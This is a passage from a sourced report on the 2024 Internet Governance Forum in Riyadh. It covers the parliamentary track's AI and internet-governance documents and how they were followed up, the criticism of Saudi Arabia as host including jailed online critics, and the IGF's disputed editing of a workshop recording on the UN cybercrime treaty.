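The output document barely covers several subjects that took up much of the discussion. Disinformation, cybersecurity and data governance appear only in the preamble. Freedom of expression does not appear at all, and neither do children, although a whole session dealt with online harms. The document contains nothing about testing AI models or what their developers must do. It encourages parliaments to regulate and to talk to each other, but has no provision they could copy into an AI bill.

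The separate version of the document is better to quote than the reprint in the IGF's annual summary. The reprint leaves out clause 2d, on shared legislative strategies, and cuts off the start of a sentence in the preamble. The broken sentence suggests a copying error. Without 2d, the reprint has only 27 requests and lacks one of the clauses that most clearly match a legislator's comment.

### The reports due in Norway

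No public record shows that the IGF and the IPU produced the progress report requested in paragraph 8. Nobody presented one at the closing session of the 2025 track, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Closing Remarks and Key Messages From the Parliamentary Track* (2025), and that year's output document does not mention one. In its schedule, the IGF (2025) said the 15-minute opening session would highlight the track's past achievements, so the organisers may have given a brief spoken account of progress there. No collection of the national reports invited in paragraph 7 has appeared either. Parliaments may have sent none, or the organisers may not have published them.

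Some participants in Norway were frustrated by the lack of follow-up. Mahabd Al-Nasir of Egypt, who was attending a third global forum, said that participants always produced very good documents but didn't know what parliaments or governments would do with them. He wanted a table showing what they had achieved from year to year. Anne McCormick of the consultancy EY suggested a review after six months and asked, "How do we make this more than talk?" The Riyadh document had set the same interval, but nobody in the session mentioned it. Richardson replied that everyone in the room shared the responsibility for acting, and that members of parliament were the central figures.

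The IPU did part of what 6b asked. In the transcript of the IGF's *From dialogue to action* (2025), the IPU's representative describes a monthly summary of what parliaments are doing about AI policy, including inquiries, reports and bills. It had 37 entries at the time, though it is unclear from the captions whether these were parliaments or separate actions. The summary lets a legislator find colleagues working on the same problem. But it does not show whether the activities followed from the IPU's resolution, and the representative did not report on how parliaments were using the guidelines.

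The representative was answering Shuaib Afolabi Salisu, the Nigerian senator who had spoken for Africa in Riyadh. Salisu was about to lead work on a cybercrime law and wanted a portal where legislators could find similar laws and comment on each other's drafts. Clauses 1c and 2d had already recommended exchanges of this kind. His request six months later suggests that these exchanges were not yet working well enough for a legislator drafting a bill. Amira Saber of Egypt similarly proposed a "digital governance radar" at the closing session, modelled on an online collection of climate laws.

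The third promise concerned the Sixth World Conference of Speakers of Parliament, held in Geneva from 29 to 31 July 2025. Richardson had told the legislators in Riyadh that the IPU would bring their conclusions to the speakers' attention and that the conference would include a panel on digital futures. As of 11 July, the panel was still planned, according to Digital Watch's *The role of parliaments in shaping our digital future* (2025). There is no record that the speakers received the Riyadh text, though the IPU may still have sent it.

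Training did expand, but the timing makes it hard to attribute this to the Riyadh meeting. Guilherme Canela of UNESCO described to the Norwegian meeting an online course run with the IPU that had reached 3,300 parliamentarians and staff from 180 countries, according to Digital Watch's *From Dialogue to Action* (2025). He said the course had started the year before, so the organisers must have planned it before the legislators made their request in late December.

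### What the 2025 track adopted

The second document, the IGF's *Output document from the Parliamentary Track* (2025), is dated 24 June and concentrates on information integrity, meaning the accuracy and reliability of public information. It fills several of the gaps in the Riyadh text. It refers repeatedly to freedom of expression and calls on parliaments to make sure that laws against online harms respect it. It also includes clauses on elections, the harassment of journalists and the protection of children.

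The parliamentarians also addressed technology companies for the first time in these two documents. They asked digital platforms to align their design and moderation with human rights, and to give researchers preferential access to data and processes from generative AI systems. They asked parliaments to set standards for algorithmic accountability and transparency, and to support watermarking and other ways of showing where content comes from. Researcher access could help outsiders find problems in a model, but the document still does not require developers to test models before release.

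The second document is weaker on international AI governance, however. It drops the request to seek consensus among UN member states on a framework, and instead calls generally for international cooperation and encourages participation in events such as the AI Impact Summit. One participant in the closing session wanted to move towards "treaties or universally binding conventions", but the text does not include this. The document repeats the request for progress reports on the IPU's resolution and guidelines, and now asks for them regularly.

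The drafting went much as it had in Riyadh. Staff circulated a draft in the morning and took comments in the afternoon, and the transcript again records no vote. Some participants wanted to delete references to civil society and to the IGF, but Richardson set these proposals aside because they did not reflect most members' views. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Mediterranean wanted the text to respect each parliament's right to regulate according to its own legal, cultural and social framework, and the final preamble contains almost exactly that wording.

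In Norway, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the EU's AI Act, described a code of practice for the most powerful AI models, which the Act treats as a possible source of systemic risk. Companies, academics and experts from outside Europe had helped to develop the code. Benifei said that public institutions had difficulty checking whether such large companies followed the rules, and needed the companies' cooperation without letting them control the process. Nobody in the English transcripts from Riyadh had described the difficulty of supervising these models so directly.

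### The IGF's mandate and later work on AI

In Norway, the IPU announced a conference on responsible AI, planned for the end of November 2025 with Malaysia's parliament, the UN Development Programme and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association. The IGF has since added a Kuala Lumpur Declaration on Parliaments and responsible AI to its list of resources for legislators.

The following month, the WSIS+20 review made the IGF permanent, which had still been an open question at the Riyadh forum. *Beyond permanence* (Cassa and Esterhuysen, 2026) discusses how the forum should develop now that it is permanent. In Riyadh, the parliamentarians had asked for support and more resources for the IGF, but not for permanent status. Vint Cerf, who chaired the IGF's Leadership Panel, asked at the closing ceremony for permanent status and about $3 million a year from the UN's regular budget. He added that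 the forum would have to earn this with more concrete results. Many governments and organisations took part in the review, and nothing shows that the parliamentarians' document affected its outcome.

The Parliamentary Track continued in 2026. West African legislators met in Freetown on 14 and 15 May and issued the *Communique* (2026) of the West African Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance (WAPNIG), which Salisu chairs. Clause 4c encouraged regional meetings like this one, but West Africa had already held one before Riyadh. By July, the IGF's website listed a 2026 output document but did not link to a text. The forum's advisory group approved a policy network on AI for 2026, one of four chosen from more than 60 proposals, according to CADE's *IGF MAG approves four Policy Networks for 2026*.

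The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The Global Digital Compact had provided for the Dialogue before the Riyadh meeting, so the idea did not come from the legislators' request. Holding the Dialogue also does not amount to the consensus on a framework that the legislators sought in clause 1b.

The IPU, the UN Development Programme and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association did run a series of events for legislators that week, according to the Association's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026). One of them, ITU's *Parliamentary Dialogue on Digital Governance* (2026), was about how parliaments turn international digital commitments into national law.

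## The criticism of holding the forum in Saudi Arabia

Rights groups objected that critics of the Saudi government could not attend or speak safely, which would exclude people a multistakeholder forum is supposed to hear. They also said that hosting would improve the image of a government that jails people for what they write online. Events in Riyadh provide direct evidence on the first claim, but the second is harder to assess because it depends on what visitors and the wider public thought of the government afterwards.

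### The campaign before the forum

The campaign began on 12 October 2023, 14 months before the meeting, when digital and human rights organisations wrote to UN Secretary-General António Guterres. In the letter, Access Now's *Joint Statement* (2023), they asked him to withdraw the invitation to Saudi Arabia, look for another location or format, and examine the human rights record of future hosts. The letter had more than 45 signatories at its launch, according to Access Now's *Saudi Arabia Internet Governance*, and later more than 70, according to *More than 70 NGOs call for Saudi Arabia not to host* (2023) by the London-based Saudi rights group ALQST.

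The signatories doubted that joining online would solve the problem, because the Saudi government had used spyware against critics at home and in exile. They also said that some of their staff could not safely visit because Saudi Arabia outlaws same-sex relations.

On 6 September 2024, 40 organisations called on Saudi Arabia to release everyone it held for online speech. Amnesty International (2024) also wanted the organisers to obtain public assurances that the authorities would not turn participants away, harass them or put them under surveillance. Days before the forum, 21 organisations complained in another statement, published by Human Rights Watch (2024), that there were still no safety guarantees. They asked for protection that would continue after participants went home, and for governments and others at the forum to speak up publicly for the prisoners.

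Some organisations boycotted the meeting, according to *Internet Governance Forum (IGF) 2024* (2024), Access Now's announcement of an online event with Saudi activists on 13 December. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch went to Riyadh.

Amnesty's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, warned against an "image washing campaign". Freedom House, which monitors political rights around the world, said the government was hosting the forum to try to "sanitize its track record". It added that authoritarian governments take leading roles in international forums to bring internet rules closer to their own views. These groups inferred the Saudi government's motive from the contrast between the forum's human rights theme and the country's record, and did not cite a Saudi document or official that stated it.

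### The prisoners

Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, was one of the campaign's main examples. Saudi authorities arrested him in June 2022 over five posts from an anonymous account with fewer than ten followers, according to Sanad's *Ignoring UN Experts' Decision*. The Specialized Criminal Court, which handles terrorism cases, sentenced him to death in July 2023 and replaced that sentence with 30 years in prison in September 2024. He was still in prison on 6 June 2026, according to HuMENA's *Mohammed Al-Ghamdi* (2026).

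The same court sentenced Manahel al-Otaibi, a fitness instructor, to 11 years in prison in January 2024 after a secret trial. Amnesty International says she was prosecuted for posts supporting women's rights and for photographs of her in a shopping centre without an abaya, a loose-fitting robe. Prosecutors first charged her under the anti-cybercrime law and later added terrorism charges. Auhoud Al-Shehail of the Shura Council described the anti-cybercrime law to visiting legislators in the session on online harms.

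The Saudi government denies that it jailed al-Otaibi for her posts. It told critics that the court convicted her of "terrorist offences" unrelated to her freedom of expression, according to Eco-Business' *Cradle of freedom?*, a Thomson Reuters Foundation report from the week of the forum. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because the trial was secret.

Her family had no contact with her for some months from December 2024, which ALQST describes as a forced disappearance. In August 2025 an appeals court reduced her sentence to five years, followed by a five-year travel ban. Several embassy officials attended the hearing, which the authorities had not allowed for years. She was still in prison on 16 November 2026, four years after her arrest, according to the Austrian Social Democrats (SPÖ, 2026).

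Two others whom the campaigners named are now free. Asaad al-Ghamdi, Mohammed's brother, left prison on 13 February 2025, according to Amnesty International. Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at Leeds University, was released the same month, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. The December statement gave her sentence as 27 years, but on 25 September a court had already cut it to four years, with another four suspended, according to Amnesty International (2025). Rights groups announced the reduction only in January, so the signatories may not have known about it.

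The courts reduced her sentence and Mohammed al-Ghamdi's within three weeks of the September appeal. International attention may have helped, but nothing shows that the appeal or the approaching forum caused the reductions.

### The workshop and its edited record

The most serious dispute at the forum concerned a workshop that Human Rights Watch and ALQST held on 18 December about the new UN Convention against Cybercrime. The speakers feared that governments would use the treaty to pursue critics abroad. The treaty requires countries to help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as any offence punishable by four years or more in prison under national law. Countries are allowed, but not required, to refuse requests they believe are political.

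Lina al-Hathloul, ALQST's head of advocacy, spoke by video because she feared she would be unable to leave Saudi Arabia if she went. The organisers put her name card in front of an empty chair. She explained that one article of the Saudi anti-cybercrime law allows up to five years in prison for material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy. Five years is above the treaty's threshold, so Saudi Arabia could ask another country for data about someone who posted such material.

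The IGF put the recording on YouTube, then deleted it on 19 December and took the transcript off its website, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Censors Criticism of Saudi Arabia at Internet Conference*. On 13 January 2025, the IGF published an edited video with an on-screen note that it had removed material for breaking the code of conduct.

Digital Watch had made its own transcript, so anyone can check it against the official one. The table compares passages from Digital Watch's *WS #202 The UN Cybercrime Treaty and Transnational Repression* (2024) with the official text, the IGF's *WS202 The UN Cybercrime Treaty and Transnational Repression* (2024).

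| What speakers discussed | Official transcript |
|---|---|
| Names of seven detainees, before a moment of silence | cut |
| A Saudi security watch list of critics living abroad | cut |
| The wording and use of Saudi cybercrime and terrorism laws | cut |
| The killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi | cut |
| Emirati help in the abduction of al-Hathloul's sister Loujain | cut |
| Loujain al-Hathloul's 1,000 days in a Saudi prison | kept |
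| Weak controls on surveillance in Colombia and Panama | kept |
| Iran's attempt to remove human rights safeguards from the treaty | kept |

The cuts also weakened Al-Hathloul's argument about the treaty. She had warned that the treaty could make other countries "complicit in abuses by Saudi authorities", but in the official transcript the sentence ends after "abuses". The transcript keeps her statement that the treaty would make "these existing abuses" worse but omits her description of them.

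### The badge, the leaflets and the hacked session

Joey Shea, the Human Rights Watch researcher who moderated the workshop, said that members of the secretariat approached her as soon as it ended and took her to a private room in the security area. In Context's *HRW condemns 'censorship' at UN internet forum in Riyadh*, Shea says she was told that the host government had complained about her over a video on Human Rights Watch's social media in which she named Mohammed al-Ghamdi. According to Human Rights Watch, the officials said that the government wanted the UN to revoke her badge, and that naming individual activists in the workshop might also have broken the code.

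Context reports that the IGF told Shea it would revoke her accreditation, then relented after talks with Human Rights Watch's head office. Human Rights Watch, however, says the officials told her they would have to discuss the matter with UN headquarters. She kept her badge, according to both accounts.

Secretariat staff also confiscated leaflets from Amnesty's stand, according to Human Rights Watch. The leaflets were about al-Otaibi and Neth Nahara, an Angolan jailed for comments on TikTok, so the confiscation affected criticism of Angola's government as well as Saudi Arabia's.

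ALQST also reported, in *Online hacks and censorship taint UN Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh* (2024), that pornographic images appeared on Zoom during an Access Now session, just after someone mentioned Khashoggi's killing. ALQST suspected Saudi interference and said the authorities were responsible for security at the event, but acknowledged that nobody had identified the hackers.

The same report begins by saying that hackers struck two sessions, the second of which was apparently the cybercrime workshop. Human Rights Watch says the secretariat deleted that recording, and the secretariat has defended the decision, so hacking is an unlikely explanation. The groups also disagree on dates. ALQST wrote on 23 December that the material was back online, three weeks before the edited video appeared.

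ALQST also said the secretariat had confirmed there was pressure to remove the material. The secretariat replied to Human Rights Watch on 22 December that it "does not act on directives from external entities, including host governments". Human Rights Watch noted that in this reply the secretariat did not deny the Saudi request about Shea's badge. These statements are compatible, because the secretariat could have received a complaint and then made its own decision. But it has not said whether it would have edited the recording if nobody had complained.

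### The code-of-conduct defence

The secretariat justified the cuts by citing a rule in the IGF's *Code of Conduct*. Participants agree to "focus discussion or remarks on issues rather than on particular actors", including individuals and governments, and to "refrain from personal or ad hominem attacks". The IGF already had almost the same wording in 2023, so the rule was not created for Riyadh.

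In a later advisory note, the IGF said that people had always discussed human rights at the forum without examining individual cases or countries. The Human Rights Council and other UN bodies have procedures for examining those. The IGF argued that excluding them kept discussions from becoming politicised, and that it applied this rule consistently to everyone.

The secretariat has a reasonable case under the first half of the rule, because Al-Hathloul spoke at length about one government and a strict reader could call that a focus on a particular actor. Its case under the second half is much weaker. Shea named prisoners before a moment of silence, which is not an attack on them, and she did not say which government had jailed each one, although she identified three as Saudi citizens.

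The defence is weakest on consistency. Human Rights Watch said that the IGF censored only references to Saudi Arabia, although the workshop also covered Latin America. That is a slight overstatement, because the IGF also cut the names of prisoners from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates and the Emirati role in the abduction. But it kept the remarks of Veridiana Alimonti of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who discussed the surveillance laws of several Latin American countries by name. A rule against examining individual countries should have applied to both speakers.

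The secretariat cut al-Hathloul's description of Saudi law as well as her accusations of government abuse. The fact that Alimonti described laws rather than accusing a government of abuse would therefore not fully explain why the two were treated differently. The advisory note applies the same principle to the practices of individual companies, yet the official transcript of the Parliamentary Track's session on online harms includes Nighat Dad's criticism of how Meta removed posts containing the word "shaheed".

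The penalty was also unusual. The code provides for investigating and possibly removing the offending participant, but does not mention editing a meeting's record. It also asks participants to "prioritise transparency and openness". The secretariat told Human Rights Watch that its decision was "non-appealable" and did not answer specific questions about how it had interpreted the rule.

Before the organisers enforced their code of conduct, civil society groups told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the UN had asked them not to single out leaders or organisations for criticism. Bissan Fakih of Amnesty said this would prevent her from discussing repression under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. The organisers described the code to the same journalists as a ban on ad hominem attacks, a narrower rule than the one they later enforced.

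### The case for engagement

The UN organising team said that hosting the forum did not mean endorsing the host's policies. It saw a chance to bring the IGF's values to countries "where challenges exist", and thought it would be a missed opportunity not to hold its first meeting in that part of the region. Saudi Arabia's communications ministry did not respond to the Thomson Reuters Foundation's requests for comment before or after the forum.

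Supporters of engagement could cite Ethiopia, which hosted the forum in 2022 despite concerns about the Tigray region. In *Call to boycott IGF in Saudi Arabia* (2023), a mailing-list discussion among non-profit organisations, one participant recalled that the Ethiopian forum had improved understanding and that the government had committed to "one or two processes". The participant called this a personal opinion and did not identify the commitments, so it is weak evidence that hosting changes a government's behaviour.

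A delegate at the Parliamentary Track's closing session offered warmer support, telling the Saudi hosts that they had "shattered a few stereotypes" and "endeared [their] country and parliament to us", according to the IGF transcript. The speaker was probably Shuaib Afolabi Salisu of Nigeria, because a later speaker credits "Honorable Shuaib" with a suggestion this delegate had made. The remark is evidence both that personal contact changed a visitor's view of the country, as supporters of engagement hoped, and that hosting improved the government's image, as critics had feared.

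The argument for engagement would be stronger if the visitors had also raised the prisoners' cases. There appears to be no public record of Lina Gálvez Muñoz, Tobias Bacherle or other visiting legislators from the European Parliament or Germany doing so in Riyadh, though they may have done so privately. At the closing session, an Argentine legislator asked for human rights to guide the regulation of technology, but nobody mentioned a Saudi case.

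EU and Saudi officials held talks in Riyadh on 17 December, the week of the forum, that covered freedom of expression, fair trials and the death penalty, according to the European External Action Service (2024). The talks were separate from the forum and the Parliamentary Track. The EU's human rights envoy, Olof Skoog, praised changes for women and called much of the country's progress "irreversible" in Arab News' *Saudi rights progress 'irreversible' due to youth popularity, says EU official* (2024).

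The main appeals and complaints were about the forum as a whole. Campaigners did not single out the Parliamentary Track or ask legislators in particular to stay away, and the reported censorship took place outside the track. But the legislators heard members of the appointed Shura Council explain Saudi online-safety law with no independent Saudi activists in the room to describe its effects.

### Taking part from a distance

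The Global Network Initiative, which brings together different groups to work on privacy and free expression in technology, criticised the choice of host in the *GNI Statement* (2024) and said it would not attend in person. It still organised one session and took part in others because it wanted to support the IGF, whose mandate was about to come up for renewal.

Remote participation kept its experts in the discussion and protected them from arrest at the venue. It could not protect them from online surveillance, which the 2023 letter had warned about, or from disruption like that at Access Now's session. Al-Hathloul also took part remotely, and the secretariat still removed much of what she said.

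The Initiative also explained why the problem could recur. The secretariat chooses hosts according to their facilities and conditions, and tries to rotate between regions and between richer and poorer countries. Because the UN provides little money, few governments can afford to host. The secretariat does not disclose which countries applied or the terms it agreed with the chosen host. The Initiative recommended a human rights review of each candidate and asked the secretariat to show draft host agreements to the forum's advisory group. Human Rights Watch wanted a stricter test that would disqualify any state unable to guarantee free participation.

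There is no public sign that the IGF has adopted either proposal. The secretariat had announced Norway as the 2025 host before the Riyadh forum ended, so the choice was not a response to the dispute. In spring 2026, the IGF told the advisory group in a note that the location of that year's forum would "soon be confirmed", with the meeting expected in December.

The IGF has changed its *Code of Conduct*, which by July 2026 asked participants to follow the values of the UN Charter, "anchored in human rights", and to promote "rights-based" behaviour. These additions would give a speaker in al-Hathloul's position a better argument. But the code keeps the rule against focusing on particular actors, and it still does not specify when the secretariat may edit a recording or how a speaker can appeal.
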